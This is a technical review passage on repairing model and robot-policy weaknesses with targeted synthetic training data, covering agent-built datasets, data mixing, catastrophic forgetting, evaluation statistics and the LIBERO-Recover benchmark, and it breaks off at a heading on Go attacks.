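In RSIBench-Data, an AI agent both diagnoses what a model is missing and prepares training data to repair it. The agent receives a description of a benchmark, permitted data sources and information about how the model performs. A fixed system trains and tests the model, and the agent can use the results to write a better dataset. It has about 16 hours and \$500 for training, and finally chooses one of the versions it produced.

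Meng and colleagues tested four agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. The model to improve was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only been pretrained.

| Benchmark | Before training | Lowest result of the four agents | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12% | 33% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 5% | 22% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0% | 1% | 9% |
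| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2026, mathematics | 30% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 61% | 52% | 65% |

In 20 of the 24 cases, the chosen version did better than the original model. Some of the gains are probably elicitation, because a model that has only been pretrained may have the ability to fix a bug but not to use the tools or submit a patch. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 12% to 35% with only 50 training records, which seems too few to teach software repair from scratch. Meng and colleagues did not compare the results with training on an equal amount of untargeted data, so the value of the agents' diagnoses remains unknown.

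The other four cases ended below the starting point. Two were on SWE-bench Multilingual, with losses of one and two tasks out of 100, and two were on GPQA Diamond, with losses of five and nine points. Chance may explain much of the GPQA Diamond losses too. The version that lost nine points had scored 64% on the same questions when the agent selected it, but scored 52% in the final test.

Regressions were far more common during the search. In 14 of the 24 cases, a later dataset beat the agent's first valid attempt. But of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended with a version that scored below that best. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 produced eight datasets in a row that left the model at or below 15%, half its original score, before the ninth raised it to 55%. An engineer who trained on the first plausible dataset without testing the result could easily have made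 the model worse.

The agents chose between versions using the same tasks as the final test, which probably makes the final scores somewhat too high. Each final score also covers only the benchmark the agent was working on, so the results would not show whether a model trained to fix software had become worse at science questions, even though the test for science questions was available.

In a smaller experiment, Kimi K2.6 prepared training data for another copy of itself and could use Claude Opus 4.8 to generate example runs. The original model solved 33% of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The first trained copy that Kimi tested solved 8%, because Kimi's conversion program had dropped the tool results from the training data. Copies trained on later datasets solved 10%, 21% and 16%.

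The agent then checked whether training itself was hurting the model's performance. It trained the model for one step on a single 39-token example at a negligible learning rate. This should have changed almost nothing, but the model solved only 22% of the tasks. After training on a final full dataset, it solved 21%.

Meng and colleagues suggest that the model was already capable and that the agent wasn't good enough to find data that would improve it. But there may also have been a problem with the way the system ran adapted models, which could explain whatever part of the drop from 33% to 22% wasn't chance. If so, 22% is a fairer baseline than 33%, and the best of the full datasets neither helped nor did much harm.

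## Adding the data without losing performance elsewhere

After generating the targeted examples, an engineer has to decide how many to mix with the old training data and how to train on the mixture. Both choices affect how the policy behaves in states unrelated to the repair.

### What a small share changes

If a share s of the training examples is new, the policy minimises

$$L(\theta)=(1-s)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\ell(\theta)]+s\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(\theta)],$$

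where ℓ(θ) is the loss on one example for a policy with parameters θ. With s = 2%, every old example keeps 98% of its weight. Suppose that one old example in 100,000 shows debris on the road, and that all the new ones do. The share of debris examples rises to 0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02, or about one in 50. A batch of 256 examples now contains about five of them, whereas before only one batch in 390 contained any.

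Even when 98% of the training mix is old data, the new examples can change the policy a lot. If the loss starts at 5 on each debris example and 0.1 on each ordinary one, the debris examples contribute 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 to the average loss and the ordinary ones contribute 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098, so about half of the initial loss comes from 2% of the data. The policy may also memorise the new scenes if there are too few of them. If 100 new scenes fill the 2% share beside a million old examples, training visits each new scene about 200 times as often as each old example.

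The share of targeted data used in training varies widely. The developer of KataGo, an open-source Go program, started a tiny fraction of its self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), this small share was meant to improve KataGo's understanding of such positions while preserving its strength in normal games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used a far larger share because they were more willing to give up some strength in normal games.

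| Training | Share of targeted data | What the targeted data is |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, from December 2022 | 0.08% of self-play games, later a few tenths of a percent | Games that start from cyclic positions |
| *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* | At most 2%, relative to the real clips | Generated videos of pedestrians, cyclists and left turns |
| Iterated training in Go, Tseng and colleagues | 18% of games | Games against an opponent trained to beat the policy |
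| Software agents, Lauffer and colleagues | 32% or 50% of the added runs | Runs that a stronger model took over and finished |
| PALADIN | 80% of runs | Runs with tool failures |

These figures don't establish a safe share of synthetic data, because they count different things and because even a small overall share can outweigh the old data in situations where the two overlap.

### Conflicting and misleading examples

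Suppose a gripper has just closed near a bowl. In the old data it always held the bowl, and the next action was to rise by 4 cm. In the recovery data it missed, and the next action is to go down by 4 cm and try again. If the camera can't show whether the gripper holds anything, the two situations look the same. A policy trained with squared error then outputs the weighted average

$$a=\frac{4\,w_{\text{old}}-4\,w_{\text{new}}}{w_{\text{old}}+w_{\text{new}}},$$

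where the weights measure how much training data of each kind there is for this situation. With equal weights the average is 0, so the arm hovers, which is wrong in both cases.

If such moments make up 1% of the old data and all of the new, a new share of only 1% is enough to make the two actions cancel out. At 2%, the old data has a weight of 0.0098 and the new data 0.02, so the average action is about −1.4 cm and an arm that is holding the bowl pushes it down. A flow-matching policy can represent both actions without averaging them, but the arm would still move down about two times out of three, whether or not it held the bowl.

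Wrong labels do similar damage, and a better sensor can't correct them. A common precaution is to leave the actions that caused a failure out of the policy's training data. *ARSTAG* (2026) generates robot data in simulation by pushing the arm off course or making a grasp fail, then having a program with access to the simulator's state resume the task. The training set includes only the program's successful continuations, so the policy doesn't learn to imitate the push or the failed grasp. *IntervenGen* (2024) also filters its generated runs so that the policy doesn't imitate mistakes, then retrains the policy on those runs and the original data together. *XPACE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, uses recorded failures to train its video simulator but excludes their actions from policy training.

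Systematic differences between generated and real inputs can make a repair useless. If every recovery comes from a simulator with distinctive lighting, the policy may learn to grasp again only when it sees that lighting. It then recovers in simulation but still fails in reality. Adding ordinary simulated runs removes this shortcut, because the lighting no longer predicts the action. Luo and colleagues' paired street scenes, with and without a pedestrian, work the same way.

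### Replaying the old data

An engineer can also fine-tune the policy on the new data alone, which is quick but risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when training on something new. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) compared this method with several that guard against forgetting. They started from π0-FAST, which completed 59.8% of its runs on ten long LIBERO tasks, and collected recovery data for the five tasks where it was weakest. A detector monitored each run for the first moment the policy seemed to need help. The simulator then returned to that state, and an expert completed the task from there.

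The table gives success rates over 250 runs for each group of five tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the penalty $\lambda\sum_j F_j(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_{0,j}$ is the old value of parameter j and $F_j$ estimates how much the old behaviour depends on it.

| Training data and safeguard | Targeted tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 32.0% | 87.6% |
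| Recoveries only | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| Recoveries only, very low learning rate | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| Recoveries only, EWC and very low learning rate | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| Recoveries and old data for the targeted tasks | 42.8% | 83.6% |
| Recoveries and old data for all ten tasks | 47.2% | 90.0% |
| Recoveries and all old data | 49.2% | 95.6% |
| Untargeted demonstrations and all old data | 33.2% | 87.2% |

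Training on recoveries alone ruined performance even on the tasks they came from. The recoveries begin partway through a task, so the policy probably lost the ability to start one. Adding old data for only the targeted tasks helped performance on those tasks but did not prevent it from falling on the others.

The last row is the control with an equal number of demonstrations of the same tasks, recorded from the beginning. It barely differs from the original policy, so the benefit of the recoveries doesn't come from the amount of data.

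But the result depends on how the policies rescale their inputs and actions. Robot policies do this using the average and spread of the training data, which Karli and Fitzgerald recomputed for the mixtures. When they kept the old values, recoveries with all the old data reached only 34.4% on the targeted tasks and 88.8% on the others. The overall advantage over untargeted data shrank to one percentage point, no better than what a very low learning rate achieved without any old data. The runs on recoveries alone also kept the old values, so the advantage of replay over the other safeguards is probably smaller than the table shows. All the scores are also somewhat too high, because Karli and Fitzgerald used the same test runs to pick the best saved version of each policy.

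*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also supports replay. It trained policies on LIBERO tasks one after another and measured how far success on earlier tasks fell. On tasks that vary the object, π0 lost 70 percentage points without a safeguard and 61 with EWC, but nothing when training also replayed 20% of each earlier task's data. GR00T showed the same pattern, and EWC did not help it at all.

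With only 2% of the old data, these large pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 points, while small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. A few steps of training on the lost skills restored them, so the models had evidently kept much of the underlying knowledge.

These results come from simulation. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) fine-tuned models on a sequence of real-robot tasks and found more severe forgetting than earlier work had reported for simulated tasks.

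Retraining from scratch on the old and new data together avoids forgetting because the network doesn't learn one dataset after the other. DAgger does this in every round. For a large model, however, starting over can discard its pretraining. In the LIBERO experiments on resistance to forgetting, π0's network averaged 65.5% when trained from scratch and 86.3% when pretrained on robot data. Retraining also doesn't resolve conflicting labels.

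### Staying close to the old policy

Replay requires the old data, which the user of a pretrained model often doesn't have. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (*RL's Razor*, 2025) looked for a way to predict forgetting from the new task alone. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also trained the robot policy OpenVLA to pick up a can, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with little loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but caused much more forgetting, especially in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on the unrelated benchmarks.

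The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old policy π₀ and the new policy π, averaged over inputs x from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right].$$

Suppose two recoveries, A and B, both work, and the old policy chooses A 90% of the time. Training it to choose A 99% of the time gives a divergence of 0.14, while training it to choose B 99% of the time gives 3.8, even though the second policy is no better at the task.

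A curve fitted to this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the network's parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the image experiment, which may be one reason penalties like EWC protect so unevenly.

The image task was to name any digit with the same parity as the one shown, so many sets of labels were equally correct. Shenfeld and colleagues identified the correct labels closest to the old policy, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of labels therefore matters more than the algorithm. For recovery data, this suggests that if a planner finds several valid corrections, an engineer should prefer the one the old policy was most likely to make.

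A simple way to get such labels is to sample the model's own outputs and keep the correct ones. On the science questions, repeatedly sampling answers from the current model and training on the correct ones caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. But if a policy succeeds with probability p, the distribution of its successful outputs has a KL divergence of −ln p from its original output distribution. Filling a deeper hole therefore requires a larger change to the policy, with a divergence of 0.7 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 1%.

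On long tasks, training on a model's own successes can also backfire, as it did with Lauffer and colleagues' larger software agent.

Adapters limit the number of parameters that can change. LoRA, a common method, freezes each weight matrix W and adds a trainable product BA of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an inner width of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Actions as Language* (2025) used LoRA to turn a vision-language model into a robot policy, which kept over 85% of the original performance on questions about images. The method also rewrites robot actions as text so that the new data resembles the model's earlier training data, which may explain much of this result. Removing an adapter restores the old policy exactly, but even a small adapter can change behaviour in every state while it is active.

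### When generated data stops a policy from learning

Reducing the share of generated data doesn't help if the generator has a systematic fault. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced the causes of one such failure in Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which applies the idea behind Dyna-Q to controlling simulated bodies. In MBPO, seven networks learn from real experience to predict the next state and the reward, and the policy then trains on data that is 95% predictions.

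MBPO, which adds generated data to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), often outperforms SAC alone on OpenAI Gym tasks. On seven of fifteen tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, it did no better than an untrained policy, even though both benchmarks use the same physics engine. Two researchers reported this failure after finding in earlier work that adding any amount of generated data to SAC made it collapse in these environments.

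The networks predicted only one step ahead, so errors could not build up over many steps. The problem started with the reward, because each network learned to predict states and rewards under a single loss, although the two had very different scales. Suppose a joint's speed ranges over 10 units and the reward over 1. With squared error, an error of a tenth of the range adds 1 to the loss for the speed but only 0.01 for the reward, so training mostly reduces the error in speed.

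In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand, the predicted rewards clustered near zero, while many real rewards were much higher. The critic, a network that estimates future reward, trained mostly on these predictions, so its estimates ended up near zero everywhere. This gave the policy no basis for choosing between actions. Rescaling states and rewards to a common spread corrected the predictions and let the policy start learning, but it still did worse than SAC.

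The other cause was that the networks predicted the change in state, s′ − s, instead of the next state s′. This is standard practice because most quantities change little in one step, but here it made the predictions much more uncertain. Neither correction was enough alone, but together they let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven failed tasks, averaged over six training runs each. The corrected MBPO still performed well on six Gym tasks.

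The remaining two tasks involve a one-legged hopper with a contact sensor whose signal jumps abruptly. Without that signal, the corrected method matched SAC at standing but not at hopping, so part of the failure remains unexplained.

Filtering out uncertain predictions did not solve the problem. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested two methods on the standing task. M2AC keeps the half of the predictions where the networks disagree least, and lowers the rewards of those predictions according to how much the networks still disagree. MACURA rejects any prediction above an uncertainty threshold and can discard all of them. Both stayed at the level of a random policy until the networks themselves were corrected, presumably because networks with the same fault can predict the same wrong reward. The test covered only one task, and neither method was tuned extensively.

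MBPO learns its generator and its policy together from very little experience, so a mature physics simulator is unlikely to fail in exactly this way, but a learned generator could. An easy precaution is to compare every quantity the learned generator produces, including rewards, with real data.

### Better averages and lost starting points

Even good data can lead to new holes if training goes on too long. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, ran robot policies several times from the same starting scene. If q(c) is the chance of success from scene c, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over scenes, is

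$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_c\left[1-(1-q(c))^k\right].$$

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, which they call reliability. For large k, pass@k measures how many scenes the policy can succeed in at all. They call this coverage, though here the word describes the policy's abilities, not its training data.

If a policy succeeds 60% of the time in one scene and 20% of the time in another, its average pass@1 is 40% and its average pass@10 is 95%. If more training raises the first success rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45%, but average pass@10 falls to 50% and the second scene becomes a competence hole.

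Something like this happened in the experiments, which covered five simulated manipulation tasks with 200 demonstrations each, and π0.5 trained on 65 household tasks. Pass@k for large k peaked early and then declined, while pass@1 kept rising or levelled off. On a threading task, Sun and colleagues ran each saved version of the policy 32 times from each of 500 scenes. Scenes where the policy never succeeded and scenes where it nearly always succeeded both became more common late in training.

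Overfitting seems to cause the late decline. Two policies trained on separate sets of demonstrations grew more alike at first, then less alike as each fitted the peculiarities of its own set. The error on new demonstrations rose most in states with few similar training examples. Training on 500 demonstrations instead of 200 generally made the decline smaller.

This affects repairs that use a policy's own successes. Sun and colleagues collected equal numbers of runs from an earlier version of a policy and from the final one, added the successful runs to the original data and trained new policies. On the threading task, policies trained with the earlier version's runs reached a pass@1 of 37.1% and a pass@32 of 88.6%, compared with 32.1% and 81.2% for those trained with the final version's runs. The two versions had similar average success, but the earlier one could solve a wider range of scenes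 and so supplied more varied examples.

They then tried to prevent the decline with generated data. A generator trained on the demonstrations produced camera observations and actions together, so that each action suited its observation. They sampled from it around the point where its actions began to lie closer to the training examples than to new demonstrations, before it could copy much. The policy's loss gave equal weight to real and generated pairs:

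$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ell]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\ell].$$

This prevented the late fall in pass@10 across the five tasks, while pass@1 held steady or improved. On another task, assembling three pieces, pass@10 was about 80% with generated pairs and below 10% without them. Reinforcement learning starting from the policy trained with those pairs reached more than 80% success, while the ordinary policy stayed near zero.

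The existing method PostBC changes the actions but not the observations. It also protected pass@10, but it lowered pass@1 on some tasks, probably because some of the changed actions no longer suited the camera images, a milder form of the conflict over the bowl. Changing only the actions is not always harmful. For the household tasks, where generating images would have taken a lot of compute, Sun and colleagues added zero-mean noise to the actions, with a spread matched to the policy's own variation. Pass@1 still improved, and the policy kept its coverage.

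The generated pairs resembled the demonstrations in general and did not target any hole, but they still helped the policy keep solving difficult scenes. Untargeted generated data is therefore a stronger control than longer training on the old examples. But the generator learned only from the demonstrations, so it is unlikely to produce a situation that is entirely absent from them.

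## Testing whether the gap has closed and nothing else has broken

Suppose an engineer retrains a robot arm on simulated recoveries from missed grasps, and its success rate on runs that begin with a missed grasp rises from 20% to 70%. If a control policy, trained with the same number of extra examples from ordinary states, reaches 60% on those runs, targeting contributed only 10 of the 50 points. For a fair comparison, both policies should start from the same checkpoint and train for the same number of steps, and the same simulator and planner should produce both sets of examples.

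The old policy and the two new ones then go through the same tests.

| Part of the comparison | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The old policy, tested again in the same set-up | Taking a change in software or test conditions for an effect of the data |
| A policy with the same amount of untargeted data | Crediting targeting with a gain that any extra data would bring |
| Targeted states kept out of training | Taking memorised scenes for a repaired skill |
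| Neighbouring states | Missing that the repair is very narrow, or that the policy now makes the correction where it shouldn't |
| Ordinary tasks, scored one by one | Missing a loss elsewhere |
| Closed-loop runs | Taking better predictions for better behaviour |
| Several training runs of each policy | Taking a lucky training run for an effect of the data |

Few studies have all of these. For example, Gupta and colleagues' comparison of office collisions had no untargeted control, and the lower path errors in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* came from an open-loop test.

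The test should include states close to those the synthetic data targeted. Some should need the same correction, such as when the gripper has missed a cup instead of a bowl. Others should look similar but need the ordinary action, such as when the gripper has closed on a bowl and is holding it. Each ordinary task needs its own score, because if success on one task in ten falls from 95% to 75%, the average drops by only two points.

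The old policy is worth retesting even when its score has already been published, because scores depend heavily on the set-up. Hugging Face's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T in LeRobot* (2025) reports that engineers retrained the robot model GR00T N1.5 on LIBERO with different software. Without any added targeted data, success fell from 92% to 82% on spatial tasks but rose from 92% to 99% on object tasks and from 76% to 82% on long tasks.

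Reporting the best of several checkpoints can also inflate a policy's success rate. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested OpenVLA-OFT every 50,000 training steps and reported the best result. If three checkpoints all have a true success rate of 95%, and each gets 500 trials, the best score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. An equally good repaired policy tested at only one checkpoint would then seem to have lost almost a point.

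### How many trials it takes

A successful repair is easy to detect. If recovery rises from 20% to 50%, about 36 trials per policy give an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual two-sided 5% level. Showing that the policy hasn't become worse at ordinary tasks takes far more trials, because even small losses there matter.

For two policies that both succeed with probability p, the 95% uncertainty on the difference after n trials each is about

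$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With p = 0.95 and n = 50, this is 8.5 percentage points either way. A real fall from 95% to 90% would go undetected about five times out of six. Fifty trials is near the top of the usual range in robotics, which *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) puts at 10 to 60. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 state how many trials a success rate is based on.

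So "no significant difference" is not evidence that a repair did no harm. Medical researchers have often made this mistake. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference found no significant one.

The proper method is a non-inferiority test. The engineer decides in advance on a margin Δ, the smallest loss that would matter, and then tries to rule out a loss that large. *Superiority and non-inferiority* explains that the confidence limit for the difference has to exclude the margin. The number of trials needed per policy is approximately

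$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})+p_{\text{new}}(1-p_{\text{new}})\big]}{(\Delta-d)^2},$$

where d is the true loss. At a one-sided 5% level, $z_{1-\alpha}$ = 1.645, and an engineer who repairs policies with a true loss of Δ will wrongly pass at most 5% of them. For 80% power, $z_{1-\beta}$ = 0.842, which gives a harmless repair an 80% chance of passing. If both policies succeed 95% of the time and the margin is two points, then

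$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,(0.0475+0.0475)}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}470.$$

At two minutes per trial, that takes a physical robot 49 hours for each policy. If the repair actually lowers the success rate by one point, ruling out a two-point loss takes about 6,400 trials per policy. A five-point margin needs only about 235 if there is no true loss, but a policy that fails almost twice as often as before would still fall within it. For a 90% success rate and a five-point margin, the formula gives about 445 trials per group, close to the 457 given by the trial-planning program *artbin*.

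The approximation is unreliable near 100%. After 50 successes in 50 trials, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width. For such cases, *Physical AI* recommends an exact Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower bound here is 92.9%.

Starting both policies from the same scenes can save trials if they tend to fail in the same ones. If each policy fails in 5% of the scenes and they share half of those failures, about 770 scenes are enough to rule out a two-point loss. Sequential tests, which let an engineer check the results as they come in and stop early, can save more. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* presents one called STEP, which needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests in numerical experiments. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the idea to graded scores, which carry more information than success or failure. However, STEP tests for a difference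 between two policies, so finding none doesn't rule out a loss.

All these numbers assume independent trials. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory where a robot does one job after another without a reset, a badly placed part can spoil several later jobs. The paper therefore recommends treating a whole run as one observation, or allowing for the dependence in some other way. On a physical robot, a camera that slips out of place can ruin a morning's trials, so it is sensible to alternate between the policies.

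Extra trials of one trained policy also can't show how much the result depends on that training run. If true success varies between training runs with standard deviation σ, and the engineer divides n trials evenly among r runs of each policy, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2\left[\frac{\sigma^2}{r}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right]}.$$

If the standard deviation between training runs is σ = 1 point, the success rate is p = 0.95, and each policy gets n = 1,470 trials, then with one training run per policy the standard error of the difference between two policies is 1.6 points. That is too large to rule out a two-point loss reliably. With five runs per policy and the same total number of trials, the standard error falls to 1.0 point.

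σ is hard to estimate in practice. *Agentic-VLA* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT's scores on each group of LIBERO tasks had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 points over five random seeds. But with 50 trials on each of ten tasks, chance in the trials alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.3 points at these success rates, so variation in training may have added little.

### Failures collected from real runs

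LIBERO-Recover, the benchmark from Liu and colleagues, is a good case to work through because they measured both recovery and ordinary success after adding recovery data. To build it, they ran six policies on all 130 LIBERO tasks without disturbing the scenes. A vision-language model watched each video and marked the moment when the run went wrong, and the simulator's records supplied the positions of the robot and objects at that moment. The model also proposed how hard each failure was to recover from, and four experienced robot operators reviewed its answers. Policies that had trained on recovery data then produced further failures. The result was 2,178 scenarios at four levels:

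1. Nothing important has moved, and the robot only has to repeat the action, as after a simple missed grasp.
2. An object has shifted or turned slightly, and the robot has to approach it differently.
3. The robot first has to restore the object, for example by moving a displaced bowl back into a usable position.
4. Something else blocks the task, and the robot has to clear it away.

Each test moves the objects by up to 2 cm. Each policy gets ten attempts per scenario, each with at most 520 control steps. The table shows recovery rates averaged over the four groups of tasks. The last two policies use models that predict how a scene will develop.

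| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| π0 | 47% | 24% | 14% | 4% |
| π0-FAST | 40% | 23% | 16% | 4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 30% | 26% | 15% | 1% |
| Wan2-Policy | 18% | 16% | 13% | 4% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

Even the best policies fail about half the time when they only have to try again. On LIBERO-100, which contains 100 of the 130 tasks, all six policies scored 0.0% at level 4.

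The ranking at the top is doubtful. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are identical to the decimal place in 7 of 16 cases, including all four levels of LIBERO-100. Two different policies would hardly ever match so often, so some of the figures may be copying errors. The decline from level 1 to level 4 doesn't depend on these two, since it appears in all six policies.

Recovery also got worse as policies carried out more actions between observations, from 4 to 32. A comparison before and after a repair therefore has to keep the number of actions between observations fixed.

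### What recovery training did to ordinary success

Liu and colleagues then trained two policies on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations mixed with 3,184 recoveries. The recoveries are human recordings, so the experiment does not test synthetic data. They made up 39.9% of the video frames in the mixture, and the scenarios they came from did not appear in the test.

| Policy and tasks | Ordinary success, before and after | Recovery, before and after |
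|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 97.6%, 98.2% | 15.6%, 17.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 98.4%, 99.4% | 32.6%, 33.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.9%, 97.0% | 24.6%, 27.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-100 | 94.5%, 91.6% | 19.3%, 23.6% |
| GR00T N1.5, Spatial | 92.0%, 93.1% | 5.7%, 11.6% |
| GR00T N1.5, Object | 92.0%, 90.5% | 26.0%, 26.2% |
| GR00T N1.5, Goal | 86.0%, 88.2% | 26.3%, 26.4% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO-100 | 76.0%, 77.0% | 13.3%, 20.6% |

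Recovery rose in all eight rows, but the gains are small. OpenVLA-OFT's average recovery rose 2.4 points, from 23.0% to 25.4%. Liu and colleagues report a starting average of 20.8%, which would make the gain 4.6 points, but the four "before" figures average 23.0%.

The most worrying result is that OpenVLA-OFT's ordinary success on LIBERO-100 fell by 2.9 points. If the tests followed the stated protocol of ten trials per task, or 1,000 in total, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points. The fall is then about 2.6 standard errors, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

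But the same protocol gives only 100 trials for each of the smaller, ten-task groups, and a score of 98.2% is impossible with 100 trials. All four of OpenVLA-OFT's scores after the repair would fit 500 trials per group. With 500, the fall is only 1.8 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from roughly no loss to a loss of 6 points. This is also the largest fall among eight comparisons, and making more comparisons makes it more likely that one looks bad by chance.

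The "before" scores have a bigger problem. All four of OpenVLA-OFT's match the ones that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 for a policy that used a different network, with 7 billion parameters, and was trained separately on each group of tasks. Their 94.5% was for the ten tasks in LIBERO-Long, not for LIBERO-100. Three of GR00T's scores also match the original ones listed on Hugging Face, and the last of these is again for the long tasks. Liu and colleagues may therefore have copied the earlier scores instead of measuring their own policies. If so, the 2.9-point fall compares different networks on different tasks, and no statistical test can show what caused it.

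Even if the scores are their own, the repair changed more than the data. Training updated all of the original policies' parameters but kept the vision encoder fixed in the repaired ones. GR00T trained for 50,000 steps with the recovery data and 30,000 without it. Each policy was trained only once, and the experiment had no control with an equal amount of untargeted data. So it can't show that the recovery data caused the fall, or that targeting caused the gains.

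GR00T's ordinary success rose in three groups and fell by 1.5 points in the fourth, and the average went from 86.5% to 87.2%. LIBERO-100 is the most encouraging row in the table, with recovery up 7.3 points and ordinary success up one point. But with 1,000 trials, the one-sided 95% confidence limit for ordinary success is still a loss of 2.1 points, so the result would narrowly fail a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin.

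The recovery gains are uncertain too, because the ten attempts from each failure are not independent. Suppose LIBERO-100 contributes 500 scenarios. OpenVLA-OFT's gain of 4.3 points there would be 5.2 standard errors if the attempts were independent, but only 1.7 if the ten attempts at each scenario always had the same outcome.

Liu and colleagues' numbers can't support their conclusion that recovery training does not transfer to the failures that arise in ordinary runs. They infer this from how little ordinary success improved. If a fraction a of ordinary runs goes wrong and the policy recovers from a fraction r of those, ordinary success is 1 − a(1 − r). With r = 0.193 and a success rate of 94.5%, a is about 6.8%. Raising r to 0.236 would lift ordinary success to only 94.8%, even if the new skill transferred perfectly. A test with 500 or 1,000 trials couldn't detect a change of 0.3 points.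 A better test would save the states in which the repaired policy goes wrong during ordinary runs and measure how often each policy recovers from them.

### Tests from the same generator

In the PALADIN study, GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries and also simulated the tools in the tests, which may have inflated the results. Training and testing a policy in the same physics simulator carries the same risk. If the simulator gives bowls too much friction, a policy that learns to pinch them lightly by the rim will pass every test there, even in new scenes, and then drop real bowls.

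van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar (2023), in *Synthetic Data, Real Errors*, measured this kind of overstatement, though with classifiers of tabular data and not with policies. They trained neural networks of different depths to generate artificial records of prostate-cancer patients. For each network, they trained a classifier on part of its output, then tested the classifier on the rest of that output and on real records. They repeated this ten times. Accuracy on real records was about the same whichever generator had supplied the training data. Accuracy on synthetic records was much higher for the deeper generators, where it greatly overstated performance on real patients. Someone who had only the synthetic scores would have chosen a deep generator for no real benefit.

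Synthetic tests don't always inflate scores. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tested a disease classifier trained on real images and found that its F1 score was 0.025 lower on synthetic images than on real ones. The classifier had not trained on the generator's images, so it could not have learned their peculiarities. The two studies differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that using the same generator for training and testing is riskier than testing on synthetic data in itself.

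Testing with a different generator can partly remedy this. van Breugel and colleagues train several generators from different random starting points and test each classifier on data from the generators that did not supply its training set. This reduces the bias, but all the generators learn from the same real records and may have the same gaps. An engineer could do something similar with two physics simulators. If a repair made with simulator A raises success by 40 points in A but only 15 in B, much of the gain may depend on A's peculiarities. But if both simulators give bowls too much friction, the comparison won't reveal the error.

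*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) argues that synthetic data can only be validated against real data the generator has never seen. Its method, for classification, is to split the real examples in half, run the generator on one half and judge the output against the other. An engineer could split a log of 200 missed robot grasps the same way, using 100 to design the simulated recoveries and recreating the other 100 on the real robot as a test.

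Such a test can be much smaller and still show that the simulated success rate is far too high. If a robot arm with a repaired policy recovers in 90% of simulated trials but in only 30 of 50 real ones, the exact 95% interval for its real success rate is about 45% to 74%, far below 90%.

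## Searching again after the repair: the case of Go

Tests on held-out scenes can show that a repaired policy handles the states an engineer thought of, but an opponent trying to make the policy fail will look for others. The best record of this comes from the Go program KataGo. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers attacked it, its developer repaired it, and researchers attacked it again, several times over.

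### The rules that matter

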